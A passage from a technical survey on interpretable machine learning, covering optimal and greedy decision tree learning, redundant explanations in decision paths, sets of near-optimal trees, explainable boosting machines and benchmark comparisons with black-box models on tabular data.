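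Several programs combine these ideas. GOSDT (2020) minimises error plus a penalty for each leaf, as in the table above. MurTree (2022) sets firm limits on depth and the number of splits, and has a fast routine for subtrees of depth two. STreeD (2023) extends the method to any objective it can compute separately for each subtree, including F1 and some fairness constraints. Van der Linden and colleagues tested STreeD on synthetic data with 100,000 records. It found optimal trees of depth four within minutes when there were 250 yes-or-no features, but took more than two hours with 300.

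### Searching fully only near the root

Babbar and colleagues asked whether the whole tree needs such a thorough search. For six datasets, they listed the trees that came close to the best objective and checked what share of the splits in those trees a greedy learner would also have chosen. This share generally rose towards the leaves. Bad greedy choices near the root affect every record, while those lower down affect few records and leave little room for further splits.

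Their program, SPLIT, works in three steps:

1. It tries all combinations of questions down to a chosen lookahead depth, using the same bounds as GOSDT.
2. It completes each candidate with greedily grown subtrees and scores the whole tree, then keeps the best.
3. It replaces the greedy subtrees of that tree with optimal ones.

On the exclusive-or data, a lookahead of one question is enough. SPLIT tries A at the root, the greedy learner splits on B on each side, and the complete tree scores 0.04. Older lookahead methods optimised a substitute such as entropy a few steps ahead, and sometimes produced worse trees than plain greedy learning. SPLIT scores the finished tree, so its training objective is never worse than a greedy tree's under the same limits.

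For a tree of depth five, SPLIT's fastest setting looks two questions ahead. With k features, its worst-case work grows roughly as k³, compared with k⁵ for a full search. On records of bicycle rentals in Washington, DC, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and GOSDT about 1,000. LicketySPLIT, a simpler variant that looks one question ahead at every level, usually needed about one second. Babbar and colleagues report that their programs were often more than 100 times as fast as competing ones, but not when the best tree was so small that every method finished in about a second.

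They describe the loss in performance as negligible and report it mainly in charts. With a penalty of 0.001 per leaf, their trees came within about 0.001 of the lowest possible training objective, equivalent to a tenth of a percentage point of error. This gap is much smaller than the differences between greedy and optimal trees on real data.

### Greedy and optimal trees on 109 datasets

Van der Linden and colleagues ran the largest comparison so far. They used 109 real datasets with two possible labels from OpenML, a public repository. Each had between 250 and 100,000 records and at most 50 features, no more than eight of them numeric. They divided each dataset into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. They converted every numeric feature into yes-or-no questions at ten quantiles, the values that divide the records into groups of roughly equal size.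 CART and STreeD chose from the same questions, so the results differ only because of how each method searched and what it optimised. The researchers used cross-validation to set the number of splits for the optimal trees and the leaf penalty for CART.

At equal depth limits, the optimal trees were more accurate on the test data, by a statistically significant margin. A second experiment used a different program, ConTree, to search the original numeric values. ConTree finished within 24 hours on 92 of the datasets and gave similar average gains, but they were not statistically significant.

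| Depth limit | Average gain over CART, yes-or-no questions (109 datasets) | Average gain over CART, original numbers (92 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 points | 1.2 points |
| 4 | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points | Not tested |

CART without a depth limit had the highest average accuracy, but it was only marginally more accurate than optimal trees of depth five, and its trees were five times as large. Limiting CART to depth five lowered its average accuracy by slightly more than 1.7 points, and a better search recovered nearly all of that loss. On these datasets, Rudin was right that much of the weakness of small CART trees comes from the search. However, the result covers only single trees, and Breiman was comparing trees with forests.

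An average gain of one to two points can hide large differences between datasets. Babbar and colleagues cite the MurTree experiments, which found a similar average but gaps as large as 10 points on some datasets. The gain also depends on the measure being optimised. When van der Linden and colleagues trained both methods for balanced accuracy, which gives the two labels equal weight however rare one is, the average gain fell to 0.8 points at depth four and 0.9 at depth five. At depth five, CART had the better average rank because it scored a few points higher on more of the datasets, while the optimal trees scored much higher on a few.

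The researchers also compared trees by their number of leaves, another measure of size. For each dataset, they averaged the test error over size limits from 1 to 16 leaves, and optimal trees had significantly lower error than CART trees. In the three datasets they plotted, the advantage was greatest under tight limits and disappeared once more leaves no longer helped either method.

The study also found that optimal trees had significantly better test accuracy when they minimised training errors directly rather than entropy or Gini impurity. The reverse was true for CART. Entropy and Gini impurity help a greedy learner choose splits that make later splits more effective, which is unnecessary when a program examines whole trees.

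### Why earlier studies disagreed

In 2017, Dimitris Bertsimas and Jack Dunn reported that optimal trees were one to two percentage points more accurate than CART on new data. In 2021, Arman Zharmagambetov and colleagues found that CART often did better, and they doubted that the trees should be called optimal. Van der Linden and colleagues reviewed every comparison they could find and attributed most of the disagreement to depth limits.

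Bertsimas and Dunn limited CART to the same depth as their own trees, at most four. When they let CART grow to depth ten, it performed negligibly better than their trees. Zharmagambetov and colleagues let CART grow to depth 30 but took their results for optimal trees from the earlier study, where the limit was four. They also ran GOSDT with such a high penalty per leaf that its trees averaged no more than 3.4 leaves on any dataset. Both findings can be true, because one concerns trees of equal depth and the other compares small trees with very large ones.

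It is easy to set the per-leaf penalty λ too high. In their experiments, GOSDT's developers set λ to 1/n to get trees of at most n leaves. With n = 10, a perfect tree with ten leaves has an objective of 10 × 0.1 = 1.0. When there are two labels, a single leaf is wrong on at most half of the records, so its objective is at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and the search, which minimizes the objective, would reject the perfect tree.

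Poor tuning also explains why optimal trees acquired a reputation for overfitting, or fitting chance patterns in the training sample. Thomas Dietterich raised the concern in 1995, arguing that an exhaustive search is more likely to find such patterns. The concern is justified if nobody tunes the tree size. On small samples from three large real datasets, untuned optimal trees of depth three did worse on test data than CART trees of the same depth, but tuned optimal trees did consistently better. When the researchers added wrong labels to synthetic data, tuned optimal trees remained more accurate than CART with a depth limit and CART without one. Under heavy noise, CART without a limit grew much larger trees and was the least accurate of the three.

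The researchers found no significant difference in test accuracy among five tuning methods: limiting the depth, limiting the number of splits, penalizing each leaf, requiring a minimum number of records per leaf, and smoothing the error estimates of small leaves. Limiting only the depth was by far the fastest, but it produced larger trees than limiting the splits or penalizing leaves.

### Whether more data closes the gap

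Greedy choices become more reliable as the sample grows, so a 2023 survey by Vinícius Costa and Carlos Pedreira suggested that the difference between greedy and optimal trees might disappear. Van der Linden and colleagues tested this on synthetic data labelled by random trees with eight leaves and a depth of three. With more than 1,000 records, optimal trees and unlimited CART trees both reached 100% accuracy, but CART used 11 leaves instead of the 8 needed. CART with a depth limit levelled off at about 98% because, beyond some point, more data only reinforced the same greedy choices. It failed to recover the true tree even with a limit of four, one more than the true depth.

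On real data the difference in size was much larger. With 10,000 training records from a dataset on electricity prices, an optimal tree with eight leaves was about as accurate as an unlimited CART tree with more than 100. As the researchers added records from this dataset and two larger ones, unlimited CART kept improving, and its trees grew to as many as tens of thousands of nodes. Trees limited to eight leaves could not benefit as much from the extra data. Here the size limit reduces accuracy, and no search can remove this loss, which is the approximation error described in the previous section.

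The same happened on synthetic data where a weighted sum of the features decided the label, which gives a sloping boundary like the diagonal described earlier. Unlimited CART was more accurate than the small optimal trees when there was little noise, though it needed many more leaves. As noise increased, the optimal trees' accuracy improved relative to CART's.

### The cost of yes-or-no features

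GOSDT, MurTree, STreeD and SPLIT accept only yes-or-no features, so users must first convert each numeric feature into a set of threshold questions. Including every possible threshold keeps the optimal tree in the search space but makes the search very slow. Using fewer thresholds is faster, but the result is optimal only among trees that use those thresholds. If the best cut in a credit dataset is at a debt ratio of 43% and the set includes only 40% and 50%, the program cannot find it.

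The measured loss is small. In *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, Tu and Fan (2026) divided the numeric features of five datasets into 5 to 100 bins and searched for optimal trees of depths two to four.

| Maximum bins per feature | Average number of yes-or-no features | Average test accuracy | Median running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 101 | 78.8% | 1.5 seconds |
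| 10 | 139 | 79.1% | 3.0 seconds |
| 20 | 202 | 79.3% | 7.3 seconds |
| 50 | 344 | 79.3% | 33.7 seconds |
| 100 | 512 | 79.3% | 119.7 seconds |

Increasing the number of bins from 5 to 20 raised accuracy by half a point, but using 100 bins added nothing more and took 16 times as long as using 20. The experiment used a single split into training and test data, and a third of the runs with 100 bins reached the ten-minute time limit, so differences of a tenth of a point mean little.

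Users can also choose thresholds more carefully. Babbar and colleagues trained a boosted model, which adds up many one-question trees, and kept only the thresholds that were useful in that model. On samples of 2,000 records from four datasets, this reduced the number of possible features from between 3,000 and 5,000 to between 40 and 60. SPLIT then ran orders of magnitude faster, with barely any change in its training objective.

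Other programs search the original numbers directly, but only for shallow trees. *ArborEnum* (2026) notes that Quant-BnB, one of the first, cannot go beyond depth three. ConTree reaches depth four on medium-sized datasets. According to *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen, 2026), ConTree does badly if stopped early because it fully optimizes the left side of the tree before starting on the right. The unfinished tree can be worse than one from C4.5. The paper's method starts from the greedy choices and gradually allows more departures from them, so it has a reasonable tree at any moment and still finds the optimum given enough time. With limited time, it outperformed ConTree on medium-sized datasets at depths four and five.

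### Larger datasets and deeper trees

Methods published in 2026 can handle more data and deeper trees, usually by giving up part of the guarantee. Tu and Fan made STreeD faster while keeping the full guarantee. When the search considers only a few features, many records become identical, and the program can merge them into one weighted record. In 150 paired runs, this made STreeD 8 times as fast on average and up to 121 times as fast, though it often did not help with shallow trees.

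Their second program searches about 20 features at a time and replaces the less useful ones after each round. At depth four it took a median of 18 seconds, while the ordinary version of STreeD typically reached the ten-minute limit. The second program also returned trees at depths five to seven, where ordinary STreeD returned none. It cannot prove that its trees are the best possible, because it may never try the right combination of features. At depths two to four, where the two programs could be compared, their average test accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

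Zou and colleagues went further, to depth eight and as many as 60 million records, while keeping the original numeric values. Their method tries different questions at the root, completes each tree with CART and keeps the best tree. It then repeats this at each question further down. On 42 small datasets, the training accuracy of its depth-three trees averaged 0.58 points below the optimum. On eight larger datasets, it beat CART by an average of 3.66 points on test data, about twice the gain van der Linden and colleagues found at depth five. But a tree of depth eight can have 256 leaves, so much of the improvement may require trees larger than people would want to read.

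Extra depth does not always improve accuracy on new data. In Tu and Fan's experiments, training accuracy kept rising up to depth seven, but test accuracy peaked at depth three on two of the five datasets, depth four on two others and depth five on the last. A limit of five questions would therefore not have reduced a single tree's best test accuracy on any of these datasets.

A limit on depth, the number of questions a tree can ask about any one case, is also different from a limit on leaves. In *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) let each question sort a feature into several ranges instead of two. With three ranges per question, a tree of depth two can have nine leaves instead of four. On 21 datasets, their trees had the best average balanced accuracy among single trees with the same depth limit, but also more leaves. A lender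 might accept the extra leaves if every refusal must rest on at most three questions, but perhaps not if the whole tree must fit on a printed page.

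## What a decision path explains and whether people can follow it

The path from the root of the lending tree to the applicant's leaf is faithful because it records exactly what the tree computed, but it can include tests that made no difference. Her path tested both her debts and her missed payments, while the refusal letter mentioned only her debts. Her debts were enough for a refusal, because the tree would also have refused her if she had missed more payments. The path also describes only the tree that the lender happened to choose, and people may not be able to make good use of it.

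### Tests that did not matter

Suppose another lender considers whether an applicant has a steady job (A), a guarantor (B) and savings (C). It approves anyone with a guarantor, and anyone without one needs both a steady job and savings. Its tree tests A first and then B on both branches. In this table, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

| Path | Decision | Tests that are enough for the decision |
|---|---|---|
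| A = 0, B = 0 | No | A = 0, B = 0 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | Yes | B = 1 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | Yes | B = 1 |
| A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 | Yes | A = 1, C = 1 |
| A = 1, B = 0, C = 0 | No | B = 0, C = 0 |

If the second path were copied into a letter, the applicant would read that she got the loan because she had a guarantor and no steady job, even though the guarantor alone was enough. Four of the five paths contain a redundant test like this.

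Testing B first would give a smaller tree with four leaves, but two of its paths would still contain a redundant test. No tree for this rule can avoid the problem. A tree without redundant tests would need one leaf for B = 1 and another for A = 1 and C = 1. An applicant with all three advantages would belong in both, but a tree sends each applicant to exactly one leaf. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proved that a tree is free of redundant tests only if minimal conditions that never overlap can express its whole rule, which is possible for few rules.

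They also proved that the redundancy can be as large as the number of features. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least one of ten warning signs. Whatever the order of the tests, one path checks all ten and finds only the last sign present. That sign alone justifies the refusal, so the other nine tests are redundant. This is true even of the smallest possible tree, so a better search for small trees cannot prevent it.

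### Finding a minimal reason

A minimal sufficient reason is a set of tests from the path that guarantees the prediction whatever the values of the other features, and from which no test can be dropped. Izza and colleagues find one as follows:

1. Fix every feature on the path at the values the path requires, and leave all other features free.
2. Free one of the fixed features and follow the tree from the root, taking every branch where the tested feature is free and only the matching branch where it is fixed.
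3. If this leads to a leaf with a different prediction, fix the feature again. Otherwise, leave it free.
4. Repeat for each remaining feature on the path.

The applicant with a guarantor (B = 1) and no steady job (A = 0) is approved. If A can take either value while B stays fixed, the tree can reach two leaves, and both approve, so the explanation can leave A out. If B can vary too, the tree can reach a refusal, so B must stay fixed, and the reason for the approval is B = 1.

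The program's running time is at most proportional to the size of the tree times the number of features. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) had already described a fast way to check whether a path contains anything redundant. Which reason the program returns depends on the order in which it frees the features, and another order may give a shorter one. Finding the shortest reason is NP-hard.

A similar method shows what would change a decision. The applicant in the last row of the table has a steady job but no guarantor or savings. Her path differs from the three approving paths on A and B, on B alone, and on C alone, so either a guarantor or savings would have got her the loan. A sufficient reason for the refusal has to include at least one feature from each of these differences, which again gives B and C.

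### How common redundant tests are

Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs, Interpretable AI and ITI. They limited the Interpretable AI trees to depth six, and an average of 32.1% of the paths in those trees contained a redundant feature. The ITI trees were deeper on average, and the figure was 46.9%. On a car-evaluation dataset, 86% of the Interpretable AI paths contained a redundant feature, and an average of 45% of the features on those paths were redundant.

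Optimal trees had the same problem. In four published examples from GOSDT and its predecessor OSDT, between 55% and 75% of paths were redundant. One path in a tic-tac-toe tree had five tests when two of them were enough. The researchers also checked 24 example trees from textbooks and other publications, some as old as the first well-known tree-learning algorithms, and every one had at least one redundant path.

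These figures may understate the problem, because the basic method treats features as independent. If "under 21" and "under 26" are separate columns, it includes cases of people who are under 21 but not under 26. These impossible cases can make an unnecessary test look necessary. Izza and colleagues describe a version of the method that can rule them out.

They conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means giving short explanations. This objection is fair against using the raw path as the explanation, but less fair against small trees themselves. Removing the redundant tests took an average of 0.06 seconds per Interpretable AI tree, compared with 70 seconds for training, and the shortened reason is still exact. Computing such a reason is much harder for several other kinds of model.

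### Many good trees, many reasons

Even a minimal reason describes only one tree, and another tree might predict almost as well for different reasons. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, introduced TreeFARMS, the first program to list every near-optimal tree for real datasets. It uses GOSDT's objective and lists every tree whose score is within a chosen percentage of the best. If the best score is 0.20 and the margin is 10%, it lists all trees that score 0.22 or less.

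Ten yes-or-no features already allow more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees of depth four or less, too many for TreeFARMS to build them all and discard the bad ones. Instead, it runs GOSDT to find the best score and then searches again with a looser bound. It discards an unfinished tree only if the tree's score would exceed the margin even with the fewest possible errors in the unfinished parts. It then joins the remaining subtrees in every combination that stays within the margin.

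The program saves memory by storing subtrees with equal scores as a group. If a question has 1,000 interchangeable subtrees on each side, one stored pair of groups represents a million trees.

The number of near-optimal trees varies greatly. These results use a penalty of 0.01 per leaf and a margin of 10%, or 15% for the voting records.

| Dataset | Records | Yes-or-no features | Near-optimal trees | Time |
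|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk2, an artificial puzzle | 169 | 11 | About 106 million | 46 seconds |
| COMPAS, rearrest within two years | 6,907 | 12 | About 265,000 | 3 seconds |
| FICO, loan default | 10,459 | 17 | About 81,000 | 64 minutes |
| Votes in the US Congress | 435 | 32 | 1 | 17 seconds |

The number of near-optimal trees also depends on the settings. With a penalty of 0.005 and a margin of 15%, the COMPAS data had 10¹² of them. Training many trees on random samples of the records finds only a tiny fraction of these trees, and most of the trees it produces fall outside the margin.

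Users can't easily tell in advance which margin will give a manageable number of trees. In *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) needed a margin of 16% to get ten trees on one medical dataset, while 13% gave a million on another. Their program, SORTD, lists trees from best to worst, so the user can stop after any number. At each question, it keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side. Suppose the best two on the left add 0.10 and 0.13 to the score, where lower is better, and the best two on the right add 0.08 and 0.09. The best combination scores 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18. Next, SORTD compares 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19 with 0.13 + 0.08 = 0.21, returns the first and saves the second for later.

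On 30 datasets, with the smallest of three leaf penalties, SORTD was on average 87 times as fast as TreeFARMS at depth four and 24 times as fast at depth five. The depth-five figure is too low, because many TreeFARMS runs reached the five-minute limit and the researchers counted them as taking five minutes. SORTD usually needed less than a second at depth four and less than ten seconds at depth five, though it took over two minutes on some datasets with more than 50 features. Babbar and colleagues extended SPLIT to approximate the set for larger problems.

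### What one tree says about the world

The counts overstate how much the trees differ, because a list of near-optimal trees could include two that express the same rule, such as the lender's tree that tests A first and the smaller one that tests B first. Other differences are real. In the Monk2 puzzle, good trees began with many different features, and the ten best had diverse structures. The first feature a tree tests may therefore look like the most important one even when starting with another would have worked about as well.

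The best tree can also change if a few records are missing. When Xin and colleagues removed 1% of the records from a dataset on restaurant coupons, most of the good trees remained good, but a different one could come first. They proved that removing 1% of the records can change the difference between two trees' errors by at most about two percentage points. If the best score was 0.20, the new best tree must have scored at most 0.22 on the full data, so it was already in the list of trees scoring within 10% of the best.

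The choice of tree can decide an individual applicant's outcome. Two trees that each misclassify 10% of applicants can disagree about as many as 20%. A letter based on the tree in use still gives the real reason for an applicant's refusal, but another equally accurate tree might have approved her.

A pattern that appears in all the near-optimal trees is better evidence about the data than a pattern in just one. Xin and colleagues calculated how much each near-optimal tree relied on each feature. In data on whether people would accept a coupon for a bar, the two features recording how often they went to bars were the most important in every tree. In the COMPAS data, features about prior offences were very important in some of the trees. Even if every tree relies on a feature, this shows only that the feature helps predict the outcome in these records, not that it causes the outcome.

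Checking thousands of trees may not be necessary to identify the most important features. Arslan and colleagues ranked features by how much the trees' scores worsened when each feature was unavailable, then compared rankings from small sets of trees with those from the best 10,000. The top five features largely matched in 19 of 29 datasets using only the best tree, and in 26 using the best 100. The full ranking was harder to recover. It agreed closely in 5 datasets using one tree and in 17 using 100.

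A lender with many good trees to choose from could also reject those that use a feature it considers unfair, or look for one that treats two groups more equally. Arslan and colleagues looked for more equal trees among the ten million most accurate for each of several datasets, comparing how often each tree correctly gave a positive prediction in the two groups.

### Studies with people

Most research on small trees assumes that fewer leaves make a tree easier to understand, and the studies that Babbar and colleagues cite support this. In *What Makes Classification Trees Comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) gave 69 people a 98-question survey about trees of different shapes. Smaller trees were easier to understand, but the most important factor was how far down the tree people had to read to answer a question. Zhou and colleagues (2018) also found that people rated trees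 with fewer leaves as more interpretable, but among trees with the same number of leaves, people rated the deeper ones higher.

The two findings about depth may be compatible. A deep tree with few leaves is lopsided, so many cases can reach a leaf after only a few tests. In a balanced tree with eight leaves, every case takes three tests. In a chain with eight leaves, a case can take up to seven tests, but the average is just under two if half of the remaining cases reach a leaf at each test.

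If reading depth matters most, minimal reasons should help people because they leave out tests. Izza and colleagues cite the known limits of human cognition to argue for short reasons, but they measured only the length of explanations and did not test them with readers.

People who can follow a model may still miss its mistakes. In the apartment-price experiments described earlier, which had 3,800 participants in total, people who saw the model's weights were worse at correcting a large error. Those models were linear, so the result may not apply to trees, but a similar problem is plausible. Someone checking a refusal against the lending tree can confirm that the applicant's debts exceed 40% of her income without noticing that she has large savings, which the tree does not consider.

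People's impressions of which types of model are explainable also differ from the usual ranking. Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2023), in *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!*, asked users to judge five common types on two datasets. The perceived trade-off between performance and explainability was much less gradual than the standard chart shows, and it varied with the data. In a second experiment, some types of explanation made complex models seem more explainable. An unfaithful explanation could also raise these ratings.

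## Additive models and the measured accuracy gap on tabular data

Besides trees, Rudin's reply to Breiman relied on additive models, another kind of readable model, which sum one curve per feature. The best known of these today is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which is trained with a method taken from tree ensembles, which combine hundreds of trees. Whether an EBM predicts as well as those ensembles depends on the data and on how carefully researchers tune both.

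### Why many trees predict better than one

Trees trained on different samples of the same loans make different mistakes. If three trees each misclassify 30% of applicants and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote misclassifies 21.6%. With 25 such trees, the error falls to about 2%. Real trees share many of their mistakes because they learn from the same records, so the gain is much smaller. A random forest reduces this overlap by giving each tree a random sample of the records and letting each split choose from a random subset of the features. Averaging also smooths the steps in the diagonal boundary described earlier. Each tree's staircase falls in a slightly different place, so the average can come closer to the true line than any one tree.

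Boosting builds trees in sequence, and each new tree corrects the remaining errors. Suppose a model predicts 120 bicycle rentals for an hour in which people rented 200. The next tree learns to predict the missing 80, and the model adds a fraction of that prediction, perhaps a tenth. After hundreds of these small corrections, the model can represent patterns that no single small tree could. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used boosting libraries.

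Both methods make the model unreadable. With 500 trees of depth six, a single prediction depends on up to 3,000 tests. Merging the trees into one would not help, because every combination of leaves can give a different prediction. Ten trees with eight leaves each allow up to 8¹⁰ combinations, or about a billion.

### Building an explainable boosting machine

An EBM is also a boosted model, but each of its trees tests only one feature, apart from a few that test a pair. Trees that test the same feature add up to a single step-shaped curve, so thousands of trees on 20 features reduce to 20 curves, which a person can print and look through.

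Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, trace the idea to 1986, when statisticians fitted smooth curves one feature at a time. In 2012, Yin Lou and colleagues replaced the smooth curves with boosted trees, and a year later they added terms for pairs of features. The resulting model is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a baseline, fᵢ is the curve for feature i, and fᵢⱼ is a surface for a selected pair of features. For a numerical outcome such as a price, g leaves the prediction unchanged. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, g gives the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Log-odds can take any value, so any sum of terms corresponds to a valid probability.

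Training takes the features in turn. The 80 loans used earlier to illustrate information gain, 20 of which defaulted, show a simplified version of the first few steps:

1. The model starts with the overall default rate of 25%, which gives a baseline of ln(0.25/0.75), or −1.10.
2. It looks only at missed payments. Half of the borrowers who had missed a payment defaulted, 25 points more than predicted, and none of the others did, 25 points fewer. With a learning rate of 0.1, the curve for missed payments rises by 0.025 for the first group and falls by 0.025 for the second.
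3. It looks only at debts. Among borrowers with debts above 40% of income, 35% defaulted, about 10 points more than predicted, so the curve for debts rises by about 0.01 there and falls by about 0.01 elsewhere.
4. It returns to missed payments, where the remaining errors are now slightly smaller, and repeats the cycle until the predictions stop improving on held-out records.

When two features carry the same information, fitting them alternately in small steps divides the credit between them. If the model fitted the first feature completely before turning to the second, the first would get all the credit. The program also repeats the training on several samples of the records and averages the results. This keeps the benefit of averaging without the usual loss of readability, because the average of several curves for one feature is still a single curve.

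After fitting the curves, the training algorithm selects which pairs of features to add. With 20 features there are 190 possible pairs, which are too many to read and slow to fit. The standard method, FAST, keeps the curves fixed and estimates how much a rough surface for each pair would reduce the remaining errors. The algorithm then fits detailed surfaces for the pairs with the largest estimated reductions. Because FAST examines two features jointly, it can find the exclusive-or pattern that a greedy tree misses.

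To make a prediction, the model looks up one number for each term and adds the numbers. This invented example uses the applicant from the lending tree, who has one missed payment and debts at 45% of income.

| Term | Applicant's value | Added to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −1.5 |
| Debts | 45% of income | +0.9 |
| Missed payments | One | +0.4 |
| Savings | $8,000 | −0.3 |
| Debts and savings together | 45% and $8,000 | +0.2 |
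| Total | | −0.3 |

Log-odds of −0.3 correspond to a default risk of 43%. If the lender refuses anyone above 30%, it refuses her, and her debts are the largest reason. She can also work out what would change the decision. If debts at 39% added only 0.1 and the joint term added nothing, the total would be −1.3, a risk of 21%, and she would get the loan.

### What a sum of curves cannot express

An additive model with two straight lines fits the diagonal boundary exactly, because the label depends on x1 + x2, while a tree needs 50 leaves to reduce its error there to 1%. On exclusive-or data, a tree with four leaves gets all four cases right, but an additive model must get at least one wrong. In any sum of two curves, the scores for "both false" and "both true" add up to the same total as the scores for the two mixed cases, but the correct labels would require the first total to be negative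 and the second positive.

A pair term solves that problem, but not the three-feature version of it. If the label is "yes" exactly when an odd number of three features are true, a model with every possible pair term still gets at least one of the eight combinations wrong, while a tree of depth three gets them all right. So neither type of model is better for all data.

Interactions are common in real data. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared several models on hourly bicycle rentals and other public datasets, mostly with default settings. The score for the two numerical outcomes below is root mean squared error (lower is better), which gives large errors extra weight. The score for diabetes is AUC (higher is better).

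| Model | Bicycle rentals (error) | California house prices (error) | Diabetes (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 141.9 | 0.728 | 0.825 |
| CART, no size limit | 58.6 | 0.720 | 0.656 |
| EBM without pairs | 99.8 | 0.550 | 0.829 |
| EBM with pairs | 49.4 | 0.462 | 0.831 |
| Better of XGBoost and a neural network | 40.6 | 0.469 | 0.824 |

The effect of the hour on rentals depends on whether people are going to work. A single curve for the hour averages the commuting peaks of working days with the midday peak of days off, and even one large tree does better. Adding pairwise interactions halved the EBM's error. Its error was still larger than that of the better black box, perhaps partly because the hourly pattern for working days also differed between the two years in the data, which is an interaction of three features. On the diabetes data, adding pairwise interactions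 made almost no difference.

Pairs also make the model harder to read. The joint term in the applicant's table depends on both her debts and her savings, so the lender cannot assign the 0.2 to either alone. By default, the EBM program fits five times as many pairs as features, which on the rental data means 13 curves and up to 65 surfaces. Koike argues that many of the resulting shapes are too irregular for anyone to check against what they know. His own model uses 15 simple hills and valleys, each covering one or two features. Its error on the rental data is 66.0, well below that of the EBM without pairs but a third higher than that of the EBM with them.

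*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes a compromise called CALM, which draws several curves for a feature and uses a short rule to choose among them. For example, the hour gets one curve for working days and another for days off. Adding a second condition, such as the year, lets the model represent a three-feature interaction with ordinary curves. Across 24 datasets, CALM never did worse than a model without pair terms, and it matched or beat an EBM with pair terms on more than half. It needed about eight more curves than a plain additive model. In a 25-person study, participants answered questions more accurately from CALM's plots than from heat maps of pair terms.

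### Correlated features make the curves ambiguous

An EBM's curves are faithful in the strict sense, because the model adds exactly the numbers they show, but they are weaker evidence about the data. Suppose every borrower's monthly repayments are 2% of their debts. A model could put the whole effect on the debts curve, the repayments curve, or any mixture of the two, and its predictions for these borrowers would be the same. The refusal letter would give a different reason in each case, and each letter would be faithful to its own model. The models' predictions would differ only for an applicant whose repayments were not 2% of her debts.

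Zhang and colleagues describe the general problem, which statisticians call concurvity. If some function h₁ of one feature is nearly equal to a function h₂ of another throughout the data, adding any multiple of h₁ to the first feature's curve and subtracting the same multiple of h₂ from the second's leaves the predictions almost unchanged. They demonstrated this on artificial data with seven features, of which only X1, X5 and X6 affected the outcome directly. X5 was the square of X3 plus a little noise. A model with the three correct features had a test error of 0.528, and one that used X3 instead of X5 had 0.539. Results varied by about 0.01 between runs, so an analyst could easily have chosen the wrong set.

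One proposed remedy is to penalise correlation between a model's curves during training. Zhang and colleagues found that this made the curves less correlated, but they still depended on each other in nonlinear ways. They suggest showing experts several good models instead of one. Researchers use lists of near-optimal trees in the same way.

### Comparisons that found little or no gap

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known comparison of additive models with black boxes in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*. They tested seven additive models and seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets, tuning every model with cross-validation, for a total of 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data. A few datasets on which an additive model is as accurate as the black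 boxes are enough to rule out a strict trade-off, but black boxes could still be more accurate on average.

The much larger benchmark by Billa and colleagues compares only readable models, so it can help someone choose among them but does not measure how their accuracy compares with that of black-box models. It tests nine methods on 137 datasets with numerical outcomes and seven methods on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, with four methods in both groups. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were consistently the most accurate for numerical outcomes. For yes-or-no outcomes, the methods had no stable ranking, and measurable properties of the data did not predict which would do best.

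The most thorough evidence on a single task comes from medicine. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used a US health survey of 442,067 people to identify those who had ever had a heart attack. They trained ten models on five random splits of the data. Before testing, they decided to treat the EBM as no worse than another model if its AUC was less than 0.005 lower.

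| Model | AUC with 37 features |
|---|---|
| TabICL | 0.8440 |
| CatBoost | 0.8439 |
| Neural network | 0.8432 |
| EBM | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost | 0.8430 |
| Random forest | 0.8407 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8405 |

The EBM met the standard against all nine alternatives. It took 0.1 seconds to assess 88,413 people, while TabICL, a pretrained network described below, took 19 minutes. When the researchers applied the unchanged trained models to the next year's survey, the AUC of each moved by less than 0.002.

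Logistic regression came within 0.0035 of the best model, so complex patterns contributed very little to predicting heart disease from this survey. The task therefore could not have shown a large advantage for black boxes, even if they have one on other tasks.

The researchers also used the EBM's readable form to narrow a gap in detection between men and women. With a single cut-off, the model detected 89.0% of past heart attacks in men but only 75.4% in women. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the gap to about four percentage points, but did not close it because other features carried much of the same information. Adjusting the baseline for each sex as well reduced it to one point. Using separate cut-offs for men and women also reduced the gap to about one point for XGBoost, a black-box model, but with the EBM people could see which terms they were changing.

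### Where readable models lose

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark that researchers update as new models appear. It uses 51 datasets, chosen from 1,053 in earlier studies, each with between 500 and 250,000 training records. It tests most methods with their default settings and 200 random ones, and the EBM's developers supplied the range for its settings, so the EBM's results are unlikely to reflect poor tuning.

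The main score is Elo, a rating system from chess. A difference of 400 points means the higher-rated model should win on about 10 datasets for every one it loses. A random forest with default settings is fixed at 1,000. These ratings come from the October 2026 leaderboard of 99 methods, which *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces in full. The last four models in the table are tuned, and their scores come from weighted averages of several versions.

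| Model | All 51 datasets | 13 with numerical outcomes | 38 with categories |
|---|---|---|---|
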